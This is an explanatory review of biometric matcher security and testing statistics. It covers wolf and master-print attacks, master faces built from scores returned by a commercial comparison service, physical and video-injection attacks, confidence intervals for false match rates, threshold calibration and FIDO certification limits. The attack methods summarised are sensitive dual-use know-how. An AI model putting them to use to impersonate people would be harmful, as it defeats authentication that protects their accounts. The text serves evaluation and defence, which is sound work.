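Une and colleagues calculated the WAP for a fingerprint algorithm that compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. Each reference has 40 minutiae, each at one of 400 positions and pointing in one of four directions. At least 25 must agree for a match. An earlier analysis estimated that a random print with 40 minutiae would match with a probability of about 1 in 2^80.

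The algorithm did not limit the number of minutiae in an input. An input with minutiae at all 400 positions agrees with every position in the reference, and each direction has a one in four chance of agreeing. The chance of at least 25 agreements in both position and direction is about one in two million. With a threshold of 10, the chance rises to about 57%. No real finger has such a print, so a limit on the number of minutiae would block this input without affecting users.

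Une and colleagues found an even stronger wolf for an algorithm that compares finger veins. The algorithm labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has a vein and the other has background. An image whose pixels are all ambiguous has no mismatches with anyone, so it matches every user at any threshold. They showed this only for the comparison algorithm, and did not find a picture of a finger that the full system would turn into such an image.

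A matcher that uses a single threshold for all inputs can accept wolves, because some inputs are close to many more references than others. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, proved that a system can keep the wolf attack probability (WAP) below a chosen limit by setting a separate threshold for each input, so that the input matches less than that share of users. The proof assumes that the system knows exactly how similar each input is to the whole population's references. A real system would have to estimate this from a sample of people, and the extra comparisons would take time.

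### Fingerprints that match many people

Phone sensors are often too small to capture a whole fingertip, so phones store several partial prints of each finger and accept a new print if it matches any of them. Partial prints are less distinctive than full ones, and every stored print gives a stranger another chance to match. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) describes an early study in which five partial prints, chosen because they matched many people, together matched 26% of users in one collection and 65% in another.

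In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) created artificial prints with the same property. They used a collection with 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. They ran an automated search for generated images that matched as many people as possible in one half of the collection, then tested the results on the other half. The search used VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, but not the other two matchers in the table.

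| FMR | People matched by one print: VeriFinger | Innovatrics | Bozorth3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7% | 25.3% | 31.4% |
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

Part of this success comes from the 12 stored prints. If the FMR applies to each pair of prints, an ordinary stranger has up to a 1.2% chance of being accepted at an FMR of 0.1%. The artificial print still succeeded about 19 times as often on VeriFinger.

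A strict threshold greatly reduced the number of matches. At an FMR of 0.01%, the limit in BIO-iTC's draft requirements, the print matched only 4 of the 360 people in the test half (1.1%). It had matched 6.9% of the people used in the search, so most of its success at this threshold did not extend to new people.

### Master faces: a failed replication and a new attack

*Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) extended the idea to faces, using an image generator and matchers that anyone could download. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) uses the word "master" for wolves that look like a real face or fingerprint, which distinguishes them from inputs such as the all-ambiguous vein image.

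The alarming early results for master faces did not carry over to newer matchers. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested two research groups' published master faces on six more recent matchers in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*. One group had reported that a single face could match 17% to 22% of people at an FMR of 0.1%. In the new tests, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people at the same FMR, about as many as an ordinary stranger's face. The other group's faces matched 4% to 11% of people at an FMR of 10%, but at most 0.03% at an FMR of 0.01%.

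Terhörst and colleagues concluded that master faces work only on the matcher used to create them. They also argued that if a matcher separated everyone perfectly, even the best possible master face would match a negligible share of people. They based this on solutions for 3 to 10 dimensions, which they extrapolated to 512. They expected the threat to shrink as matchers improved.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim et al., 2026) showed that recent matchers are still vulnerable if the attacker can query the matcher that the target uses. Many products use a commercial face comparison service, and the provider's name is often public. An attacker can then buy access to the same service and use its scores to learn where people's embeddings crowd together. The table shows the share of people in Labeled Faces in the Wild whom the attack faces matched at an FMR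 of 1 in 10,000. ElasticFace is a public matcher and CompareFaces is an Amazon service.

| Matcher and number of attempts | Ordinary strangers' faces | Master faces made with a different matcher | Master faces made for this matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, 5 attempts | 0.054% | 0.090% | 0.441% |
| ElasticFace, 30 attempts | 0.325% | 1.183% | 1.685% |
| CompareFaces, 5 attempts | 0.049% | 0.039% | 0.143% |
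| CompareFaces, 30 attempts | 0.294% | 0.468% | 0.817% |

In tests on two collections of faces, with 5 to 30 attempts, the master faces made for these two matchers matched 2.0 to 8.2 times as many people as strangers' faces did at this FMR. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, they matched 1.75 to 9.5 times as many. These stricter-threshold ratios are less certain because some depend on very few matches. One fourfold improvement comes from matching about four of 10,572 people (0.040%).

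The chance of getting into any one account is still small, but it matters more when a system searches many references. If a door compares each visitor with 500 employees and the comparisons are independent, at least one of five strangers' faces gets in about 22% of the time at the CompareFaces rate in the table, compared with about 51% for five tailored master faces.

The faces made for CompareFaces look like white men, yet they matched women and people from other ethnic groups. A guard comparing the pictures would therefore have rejected many pairs the matcher accepted. Paik and colleagues used only digital images and did not attack any product in use. They suggest that providers could make the attack harder by adding random noise to the scores they return.

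### Physical and digital attacks on current matchers

Most attacks on face matchers start from a real face and change it. Digital attacks alter the picture after it is taken. Physical attacks use objects or light in front of the camera, such as printed glasses, stickers or infrared lamps. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers on physical attacks. Faint changes spread over a whole picture rarely survive printing and photographing, so physical attacks concentrate their changes on a small area. They must also work under different lighting and camera angles, and often against a matcher whose details the attacker does not know.

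Some of these attacks have succeeded outside the laboratory, but Wang and colleagues note that researchers mostly test older, well-known matchers. The published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the newest products resist such attacks.

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that training a network on altered pictures can defend it against the attacks used in training but leave it open to others. A laboratory that repeats only those attacks may therefore overestimate the protection. Physical attacks also have to get past any checks for presentation attacks, such as masks and printed photographs, which laboratories test separately.

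### What a failed search establishes

A failed search shows only that one method found nothing with the time and access it had. Terhörst and colleagues' negative result was correct for the images they tested, but it did not rule out better master faces. Searches can only establish a lower bound on the wolf attack probability (WAP), and an upper bound requires a proof that covers every input.

If a matcher rejects a million random vectors, we can be 95% confident that it accepts less than about three millionths of the space they were sampled from. This limit applies only to the kind of input sampled. The curved SVM accepted nine times as many random pictures as random embeddings, so testing only embeddings would have underestimated the risk from pictures.

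A report on a failed search should therefore state whether the testers could submit embeddings, pictures or only a face in front of a camera, and whether they could see the network's weights, its scores or only its decisions. In the results for ElasticFace, five master faces made with its scores matched almost five times as many people as five made with another matcher, so the testers' access can greatly affect what a search finds.

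The effort put into the search matters just as much. Bontrager and colleagues searched for three days per fingerprint, and Paik and colleagues spent about $100 on queries to Amazon's service before making at most 30 attempts. Reports should count attempts on the target separately from queries to a separate copy, because a product can lock an account after a few failures but cannot limit queries elsewhere. Yet Wang and colleagues list only three studies that report the number of queries. A company's announcement that testers failed to fool its matcher means little if they had 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and considerably more if they had the matcher's weights for a month.

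## How many people a false match rate needs behind it

When a system is tested on ordinary strangers, the strength of the evidence for a low FMR depends more on the number of people than on the number of comparisons. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, study how to calculate the uncertainty of a measured error rate. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, asks how many people a developer needs to guarantee that the FMR stays below a target.

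### The rule of three and its trap

If the true FMR is p, the chance of finding no false match in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n independent comparisons without a false match, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the FMR is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the FMR is below 0.01% at this confidence level takes about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match.

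Suppose a tester photographs 1,000 people once each and compares everyone with everyone else. That makes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons, but they are not independent, because each photograph appears in 999 of them. The rule of three assumes independence, so even if none of the pairs match, it does not justify an upper bound of 3/499,500, or about 6 in a million. To get comparisons that share nobody, the tester would have to split the 1,000 people into 500 separate pairs. If none of those match, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about a thousand times higher.

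Which figure is right depends on why false matches happen. If each one is an accident involving two particular photographs, the lower figure is about right. At the other extreme, suppose a small share q of the population matches everybody. A test of 1,000 people shows no false matches only if it includes none of them, which has probability (1 − q)^1000, so q could be as high as 0.3%. A comparison gives a false match if either person belongs to this group, so the FMR could be about twice as high, or 0.6%. In that case the other 499,000 comparisons don't lower the limit already given by the 500 separate ones.

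Most populations probably lie in between. Suppose the unusual people each match 1% of strangers. Having one of them in the test would cause about ten false matches, so a test with no false matches again limits their share of the population to about 0.3%. The FMR could then be as high as 2 × 0.3% × 1% = 0.006%, or 60 in a million. This is ten times the optimistic bound and a hundredth of the cautious one.

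### Lambs and wolves

George Doddington and colleagues gave such people animal names in a 1998 study of speaker recognition, and *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) applies the names to faces. Sheep are easy to recognise, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at imitating others. These wolves are real people, unlike most of the inputs researchers look for when estimating the wolf attack probability.

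The cosine score is the same whichever of the two photographs comes first. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) points out that lambs and wolves are the same people in a symmetric matcher like this. The study gave both labels to the 15 people out of 568 with the highest impostor scores. Every group has a top 15, so the labels alone do not show how unusual these people are. The study also warns that the categories are not stable and depend on many factors.

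### How dependence enters the variance

Fogliato and colleagues consider G people with M images each. For two people i and j, they compare every image of one with every image of the other and call the share of false matches Y_ij. The estimated FMR is the average of Y_ij over all pairs. For the FNMR, they compute the share of failed comparisons among each person's own images and average it over the G people.

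The variance of the FNMR estimate is simple, because different people's results are independent. It equals the variance between people divided by G. For the FMR, the variance has two parts:

Var(estimated FMR) = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

V is the variance of Y_ij, and C is the covariance between two results that share a person, such as Y_12 and Y_13. If a false match between persons 1 and 2 doesn't change the chance of one between persons 1 and 3, C is zero. If some people match strangers more often than others, C is positive. The V term shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people, but the C term shrinks only in proportion to that number, so the C term usually dominates in a large test. With one image per person, treating all comparisons as independent amounts to leaving out the C term.

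In the example where 0.3% of people match 1% of strangers, V is about 0.00006 and C about 0.0000003. With 1,000 people, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.0036%. The first part of the variance alone would give 0.0011%. The 499,500 comparisons therefore give the same precision as about 46,000 independent ones.

This effective number also depends on the threshold. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves a related result for data that come in separate groups, such as pupils in classrooms. Suppose someone uses a sample to estimate the cutoff that 90% of a population falls below. The true share below the estimated cutoff varies from sample to sample, and groups of size m multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how strongly members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. Since ρ can change with the cutoff, a dataset has no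 single effective sample size.

Khazem measured a similar effect when comparing images. His "zoo index" is the variance of the individual match rates divided by the square of their average. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, it ranged from 0.4 to 3 at an FMR of 1%, and from 4.9 to 76 at 0.01%. According to his formula, 499,500 comparisons among 1,000 images would be equivalent to 8,000 to 55,000 independent ones at an FMR of 1%, and 31,000 to 250,000 at 0.01%. His images show products, birds and other objects, so the figures for faces may differ.

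### Wald, Wilson and bootstrap intervals

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true error rate in 95% of repeated tests. If it does so less often, statisticians say it under-covers.

The Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for accurate matchers. If a test finds no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the matcher could never fail. The paper by Fogliato and colleagues also misprints the Wald formula for the FMR, omitting a factor of 4 that its theorem requires, so anyone who copies the formula will get intervals half as wide as they should be.

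The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is compatible with the observed one. With n independent comparisons and no errors, it runs from zero to 3.84/(n + 3.84). Fogliato and colleagues adjust it for dependence by replacing n with an effective number of comparisons:

N* = FMR (1 − FMR) / Var(estimated FMR)

They never let N* fall below G/2, the number of separate pairs. A test without errors provides no information about the variance, so N* takes this minimum value. For the error-free test of 1,000 people, the upper limit is 3.84/503.84, or 0.76%. This is slightly higher than the 0.6% from the rule of three because the Wilson interval splits its 5% chance of error between two sides.

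The bootstrap draws many artificial datasets from the real one and uses the spread of their error rates as the interval. Fogliato and colleagues compare four versions, which differ in what they draw. The table shows how these and the two Wilson intervals performed in simulations with 50 people.

| Method | How it handles shared people | True FMR of 1% | True FMR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Wilson | Uses the effective number of comparisons | About right | About right |
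| Naive Wilson | Treats all comparisons as independent | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Subsets bootstrap | Draws people and keeps all their comparisons | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Two-level bootstrap | Does the same, then redraws single comparisons | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Vertex bootstrap | Draws people and keeps only comparisons among them | About right | Too wide |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Counts each person twice or not at all, at random | About right | Too wide |

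The subsets bootstrap is popular in biometrics, but it resamples only one of the two people in each comparison, while a new test would replace both. When most of the variance comes from dependence between comparisons that share a person, the bootstrap's variance estimate is only a quarter of the true value, so its intervals are half as wide as they should be. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about two-thirds of the time.

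### Fifty people with five images each

In the simulations, Fogliato and colleagues gave each of the 50 people five artificial embeddings of 128 numbers. They made each embedding by adding random noise to a fixed set of values for that person. Each dataset produced 30,625 impostor comparisons and 500 genuine ones. The researchers set thresholds with known error rates, generated up to 1,000 datasets and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

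The naive Wilson interval covered the true FMR less often as the number of people rose from 5 to 100, because it narrowed much faster than the true uncertainty did. The adjusted Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout. In one illustration, two matchers both had a true FMR of 10%, but the naive Wilson, subsets and two-level intervals could have led a tester to conclude that one was worse.

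Rare errors cause a different problem. At an FNMR of 0.1%, a test with 500 genuine comparisons produces half an error on average. If the comparisons were independent, about 61% of such tests would find no errors. Every bootstrap sample drawn from an error-free test is also error-free, so all four versions of the bootstrap give an interval containing only zero. This explains why they under-covered severely at low FNMRs.

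Fogliato and colleagues then used MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs of 65,000 people. They kept at most ten images per person and computed embeddings with a public face network. They set thresholds on half of the data and repeatedly drew groups of 50 people from the other half. At an FMR of 0.01% and an FNMR of 0.1%, the vertex and double-or-nothing intervals had coverage far below the nominal level, and the adjusted Wilson interval did better. At FMRs of 0.1% and 1%, all the methods tested on MORPH had roughly the right coverage.

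At an FNMR of 1%, however, every interval, including the recommended one, contained the true error rate less often than its stated confidence level. The researchers suggest that different people's results may not have been independent. Photographs taken on the same day may share a camera, background and lighting, which can make several people's comparisons fail together. None of the six methods accounts for this dependence. The true error rates were also estimates, which may explain part of the shortfall.

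They recommend the adjusted Wilson interval. They accept the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps when errors are common relative to the size of the test, and they strongly advise against the other three methods. Tests on voices, animal species and product reviews gave similar results. They did not study one-to-many searches, so the recommendation does not cover the FPIR.

The paper also helps with planning a test. With ten images of each of G people, the half-width of the interval for the FNMR is roughly √(FNMR/(10G)). At an FNMR of 0.01%, 1,000 people give an interval of plus or minus 0.01 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Extra images of the same people help only up to a point. At an FNMR of 1%, one level of precision required about 820 people with five images each, 400 with ten or 300 with fifteen. Going from ten images each to fifteen therefore reduces the number of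 people but raises the total number of images from 4,000 to 4,500. The images must also vary as much as they will in use, because ten nearly identical images give little more information than one.

If a tester can run only a limited number of impostor comparisons, Fogliato and colleagues recommend using each person as few times as possible. With G people and up to G/2 comparisons, this means pairing people so that nobody appears twice.

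### Researchers who still count comparisons

Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, give simple rules based on the number of comparisons. To measure an error rate to within about 6% of its value, with 95% confidence, the number of comparisons a tester needs is 1,000 divided by the error rate. Measuring an FMR of 0.1% this precisely would take a million comparisons. By their measure, 18 FNMRs and 11 FMRs in published results on 62 datasets were uncertain by more than half of the reported value.

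The rules assume that comparisons are independent, and the paper acknowledges that they do not directly account for the number of people. One of the datasets contains brain-wave recordings from 109 people, which yield 469 million impostor comparisons. Under the 6% rule, that appears to be enough to measure an FMR as low as 2 in a million. But 109 people can form only 54 pairs in which no one appears twice, and 54 comparisons with no false matches would support an upper bound on the FMR of about 5.6%.

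Fallahi and colleagues tested their measure by repeatedly drawing random comparisons from three face datasets. The spread of the results agreed closely with their formula, with correlations of at least 0.97. However, every draw came from the same collection of people, so the experiment could not show how much the error rate would change with new people. The researchers describe their measure as a lower bound on uncertainty, so the 29 published rates that look unreliable by this measure are probably even less reliable.

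Studies still differ in whether they resample pairs or people. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) resamples pairs when it compares biometric matchers, and notes that this can understate the variance because the same people appear in many pairs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) resamples people, drawing 2,000 artificial datasets, and recomputes the threshold in each dataset before measuring the FNMR. This matters because in a report of "the FNMR at an FMR of 0.01%", both the FNMR and the threshold meant to give that FMR are uncertain.

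### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Developers often choose a threshold by comparing every pair of people in a calibration set, a group whose identities they know. For a target FMR of 0.01%, they pick the score that only 0.01% of these impostor pairs exceed. Khazem shows why this gives no guarantee. Suppose one person in a group of 1,002 matches everybody, and a developer randomly chooses 1,000 of the group for calibration. The probability that this person is one of the two left over is 2/1,002. If that happens, the calibration scores show no sign of the problem, but comparing the remaining two people produces a false match unless the threshold is above the unusual person's scores.

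A threshold fixed in advance at or below those scores therefore cannot guarantee an FMR under about 0.2%, even with almost half a million calibration pairs. If unusual people match only a share ρ of others, the limit is about 2ρ/m for m calibration people. This is a worst case over all possible populations. A particular network may do much better, but the developer cannot rely on that without further assumptions.

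Khazem's method, COVE, avoids the limit by also using the two images that the system has to compare:

1. Collect one image from each of m people and compute the scores of all pairs.
2. When a new image and a reference arrive, compare them with each other and compare each of them with all m calibration images.
3. Rank the score between the new image and the reference among all N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 pairs, counting ties against it.
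4. Multiply N by the target FMR, round down to a whole number k, and accept if the rank is k or better.

One image from each of three calibration people, plus the new image and the reference, makes five images and ten pairs. For a target FMR of 10%, the system accepts only if the new image and the reference have the highest score of all ten pairs. If they belong to two strangers from the same population as the calibration people, nothing distinguishes their pair from the other nine, so it scores highest at most one time in ten. This bound does not require the pairs to be independent.

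COVE applies a stricter test to someone who resembles many people. Suppose the new image scores 0.45 with the reference, and no two calibration people score above 0.31 with each other. A threshold based on the calibration pairs would probably accept the match. But if the new image also scores 0.50 with one of the calibration people, COVE ranks its match with the reference second and rejects it.

The table shows the fewest calibration people each method needs before it can accept anyone. The last two columns are for fixed thresholds based on separate pairs, and the 95% column follows from the rule of three.

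| Target FMR | COVE, guaranteed on average | Fixed threshold, guaranteed on average | Fixed threshold, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44 | 1,998 | about 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 140 | 19,998 | about 60,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1,413 | about 2 million | about 6 million |

COVE guarantees the FMR only on average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn, but a developer normally draws only one. In the experiments, the FMR for a given calibration set was above COVE's guaranteed level in a median of 46% of draws. Anyone who wants 95% confidence in one particular threshold, without further assumptions, still needs the numbers in the last column. COVE also changes the matcher, because a phone or border gate would have to store the calibration embeddings and make 2m extra comparisons for every decision, although this takes very little time.

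### Results on products, birds and cars

Khazem tested COVE with eight general-purpose image networks on six collections of images, which showed products, birds, cars, clothes, landmarks and everyday objects. He did not study faces. The guarantee also applies to a face matcher if the assumptions hold, but the acceptance rates may differ.

For each setting, he drew 200 or 500 calibration sets and tested each with 500,000 impostor pairs and 20,000 genuine ones. In 903 measurements, the median ratio between COVE's actual FMR and its guaranteed level was 1.001, and no measurement differed significantly from that level. With the usual method of picking a threshold from all calibration pairs, the FMR exceeded its target by more than 10% in 36% of cases and reached 2.87 times the target.

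He also tested a threshold set with a 95% confidence bound that treats the pairs as independent. Its FMR should exceed the target in at most 5% of calibration sets, but it did so in a median of 8% of sets with up to 30 identities and 42% of sets with 3,000 or more. The naive Wilson interval had also deteriorated as the number of people grew.

COVE accepted almost as many genuine pairs as an ideal threshold computed from 50 million impostor pairs. In 374 cases where the fixed thresholds whose guarantee holds on average accepted no pairs, COVE's acceptance rate had a median of 100% of the ideal threshold's rate and never fell below 83% of it. Absolute acceptance rates were often low, however. With 1,000 product identities and a target FMR of 0.001%, COVE accepted only 6% to 10% of genuine pairs, and the ideal threshold did no better. These general-purpose networks separate similar products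 badly, which a statistical guarantee cannot correct.

### Exchangeability and changes of population or camera

COVE's guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the images among the calibration people and the two people being compared would not change the probability of any result. This holds if all these people are random members of one population and the system captures their images in the same way. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence between pairs, but real systems can easily violate it.

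If a developer calibrates a matcher on office workers and an airport then uses it on families, the pairs being compared no longer behave like the calibration pairs, because relatives resemble each other more than random strangers do. The same happens if every calibration image comes from a webcam but the reference is a scanned passport photograph. An impostor who picks a lookalike's passport causes the same problem, because the two people are not a random pair. Adding more calibration people from the wrong population only measures the wrong error rate more precisely.

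Khazem tested this by calibrating on six product categories and using the matcher on six others. COVE's actual FMR ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its guaranteed level. The pair-based confidence bound did even worse, exceeding its target in up to 100% of draws.

*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) found much larger shifts with faces. The study concerns the EU's Entry/Exit System, which checks travellers from outside the EU. The rules set error limits for the central system but do not specify how member states should choose thresholds for their own checks. Using one small face network, Apila set thresholds on a collection of generated faces with 14,889 identities and applied them to another with 10,000.

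| Target FMR | Actual FMR on the other collection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.39% | 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.574% | 57 |
| 0.001% | 0.132% | 132 |

Each collection provided 100 million impostor comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. The ratio grows at stricter settings because the threshold then depends on the few highest impostor scores, where the two collections differ most.

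Thresholds set on the smaller collection were too strict for the larger one. A threshold set for an FMR of 0.1% on the smaller collection gave 0.0006% on the larger. The same threshold rejected 28% of genuine pairs on real photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) warns that a threshold that meets a target FMR on Labeled Faces in the Wild may not meet it on generated faces.

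Apila recommends using generated faces only for a first estimate. Before relying on a threshold, a border agency should test it on real images like those its own equipment will capture, and add a safety margin if the target FMR is very low.

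## What certification laboratories test before approving a biometric product

Few companies that buy a fingerprint sensor or a face matcher can recruit hundreds of people to test its threshold. Certification lets them rely on a laboratory's test instead. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, has run a certification scheme since 2018. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the scheme's limits and procedures. Version 4.1 is the active version, according to the Alliance's *Resource Documentation*.

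The scheme has one programme for biometric components in phones and other devices that people use to sign in, and another for remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with the photograph in an identity document. In both, the laboratory tests everything from the sensor to the decision, so the certification covers the matcher, unlike in Tokeneer.

### Volunteers, attempts and error limits

The vendor sets the threshold and decides how many attempts make up one transaction, which should last no more than 30 seconds. The laboratory keeps both fixed throughout the test. It measures the false accept rate (the share of impostor transactions that the product accepts) and the false reject rate (the share of genuine transactions that it rejects). A genuine transaction also counts as rejected if the sensor never captures a usable sample.

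Device components can reach four levels:

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers for error rates | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate | below 1% | below 0.01% | below 1% | below 0.01% |
| False reject rate | below 7% | below 5% | below 7% | below 5% |
| Artefacts accepted, for each type | up to 15% | up to 15% | up to 7% | up to 7% |
| Vendor's own error rates | required | optional | required | optional |

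The number in a level's name describes resistance to artefacts such as printed photographs, and the plus sign describes the size of the accuracy test. A BioLevel 2 product has therefore passed a weaker accuracy test than a BioLevel 1+ product. (One paragraph of the requirements assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+ instead, but the document's statistical section agrees with the table.)

All the volunteers are adults. Three age groups (18 to 30, 31 to 50, and over 50) must each make up 25% to 40% of them, as must each of three ranges of skin tone. Men and women must each make up 40% to 60%. The group should not include identical twins. For fingerprints, up to four fingers of one person can count as separate volunteers, so 123 people can be enough for a test that needs 245 volunteers.

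The procedure follows ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric performance. Volunteers practise with the product, enrol and then complete ten genuine transactions each. For a face matcher, they vary the lighting, their pose and their expression. The laboratory may discard data only for reasons it fixed in advance and that do not depend on the scores. The product saves the samples from each transaction, and the laboratory later uses offline software to compare them with the other volunteers' references. To make sure that this software behaves like the product, the laboratory first replays the genuine transactions and checks that every decision is the same.

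With 245 volunteers, this produces up to 245 × 244 × 10 = 597,800 impostor transactions. The laboratory uses a bootstrap to calculate an upper confidence bound for each error rate, and the bound must be below the limit. The confidence level is 80%, so if the bound works as intended, a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about one time in five. In a simulation with half as many impostor transactions, the FIDO Alliance found that a product could pass with up to 23 false accepts in 298,900, or about one in 13,000. At 95% confidence, the maximum would have been 17.

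That simulation spread the errors randomly over all comparisons, but in reality a few people may cause most of them. FIDO's bootstrap draws volunteers at random and then draws a separate set of references for each. Fogliato and colleagues found that a very similar two-level method gives intervals that are too narrow. The true confidence level may therefore be lower than 80%.

If a test finds no false accepts, the requirements allow a version of the rule of three for 80% confidence, which sets the upper bound on the false accept rate at 1.61 divided by the number of pairs. For 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs, the bound is about 0.0054%. But only 122 pairs can be formed if each person is used just once, and 1.61/122 is 1.3%. For false rejects, the FIDO Alliance applies the same rule more cautiously by counting people instead of transactions. If 25 volunteers produce no false rejects, the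 bound is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% limit.

### Figures that vendors report themselves

A laboratory test with 25 people cannot support a false accept rate of 0.01%, so at BioLevels 1 and 2 the vendor has to supply that figure from its own data. Vendors at any level can claim a rate of one in 10,000 if they test at least 245 people, or one in 100,000, the lowest rate they can claim, if they test at least 775. Vendors must use the same system and threshold as in the laboratory.

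The laboratory checks the vendor's report but does not repeat the vendor's test. The FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024) treats self-reported results as "checklist items" that need no comprehensive analysis. However, the false accept rate in the laboratory's own data must not exceed the vendor's figure, which provides some check on the vendor's claim. With 25 volunteers and 6,000 impostor transactions, a single false accept gives a rate of one in 6,000, which exceeds a claimed rate of one in 10,000. If the transactions were independent, a product with that claim and a true rate of one in 2,000 would pass only about 5% of the time. The check is weaker than this calculation suggests because all 6,000 transactions involve the same 25 people and so are not independent.

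The claimed rate also limits how many fingers a user can enrol. The combined rate for all enrolled fingers, calculated in the same way as the FPIR of a search, must not exceed 0.01%. A vendor can allow five fingers if it claims a rate of one in 50,000, but only one finger if it claims one in 10,000.

### Attacks with photographs, videos and masks

To test resistance to presentation attacks, which the false accept rate leaves out, laboratories make artefacts and try to unlock the product with them. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for these tests, defines how to measure and report the results, and certification schemes add their own pass limits. The FIDO Alliance divides attacks into three levels of difficulty:

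| Level | What the attacker needs | Examples for faces | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no special skill | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone screen, simple deepfake made from one photograph | 6 |
| B | Up to a week, some skill | Video on a screen, paper mask, simple deepfake made from video | 8 |
| C | More than a week, expert skill | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake | 0 |

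For each of the 14 types, the laboratory makes one artefact for each of 15 volunteers and uses it in ten transactions, for a total of 210 artefacts and 2,100 attacks. Testers first confirm that each artefact is good enough for a fair test, for example by using it to unlock another system that has no attack detection. An attack succeeds only if the product accepts the artefact as the enrolled person. If the sensor does not react to the artefact, the attack counts as failed.

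The laboratory scores each type of attack separately, so good results against photographs cannot make up for poor results against masks. At most 22 of the 150 attacks of each type may succeed at BioLevels 1 and 1+, and at most 10 at BioLevels 2 and 2+. Remote identity checks must meet the limit of 10 per type and also accept no more than 84 of all 2,100 attacks.

These limits apply to the measured rate, without a confidence bound. If 10 of 150 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 6.7%, but the 80% upper bound would be about 9% even if the attacks were independent. Both limits are far above the false accept rate. If a phone allows five transactions and accepts one type of mask 7% of the time, an attacker with that mask gets in about 30% of the time, compared with at most 0.05% for an ordinary stranger at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

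### What zero successful attacks supports

Suppose a laboratory attacks a product ten times with each of 15 paper masks of one type, and the product rejects all 150 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%, on the true acceptance rate, with 95% confidence. But if a mask made for a particular person either always works or never works, its ten attacks count as one. As many as 18% of people could then be vulnerable to such a mask, because if 18% were vulnerable, all 15 masks would still fail about 5% of the time (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05).

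Even the 18% figure applies only to masks made by the same recipe, because a statistical bound covers future attacks only if they come from the same population as the tested ones. Attackers can buy the product, try other materials at home, and use whichever works. The risk therefore depends on the best attack rather than the average one, as with the wolf attack probability. If a product rejects all 14 tested types but always accepts a fifteenth, an attacker who finds the fifteenth will succeed every time.

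The choice of artefacts makes the sample even less representative. The laboratory has to send the vendor its recipes and materials well before the test, which lets the vendor prepare for those attacks and leave the product open to others. The 14 types may also resemble each other, because two models of printer count as two types. To limit this problem, the laboratory must tailor four of the Level B types to the product's technology, and FIDO staff must approve the selection.

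### Video that bypasses the camera

An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds a stored or generated video directly into the software, for example through a program that imitates a webcam. Remote identity checks are particularly exposed because the attacker controls the phone or computer. Injection also makes attacks with faint pixel changes practical.

FIDO's artefact tests do not cover injection attacks. For remote identity checks, the vendor must describe how its product protects against injected and replayed video, and the laboratory reviews this description without attacking the product. One possible protection is to shine a random sequence of colours on the user's face and check that the video shows the same sequence. The FIDO Alliance says that future versions may add penetration tests, in which laboratory staff would attack the product.

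In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published the first edition of CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which specifies how to test a product against injected data. The Swedish standards institute, SIS, published a newer edition under the same title in 2026. The laboratory injects false data and also checks that the product still accepts genuine users. The specification doesn't cover presentation attacks or how to evaluate cryptographic protections, so a product needs other tests for those.

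According to iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, the specification allows a product to reject up to 15% of genuine users. That is at least twice as high as FIDO's limits for false rejects.

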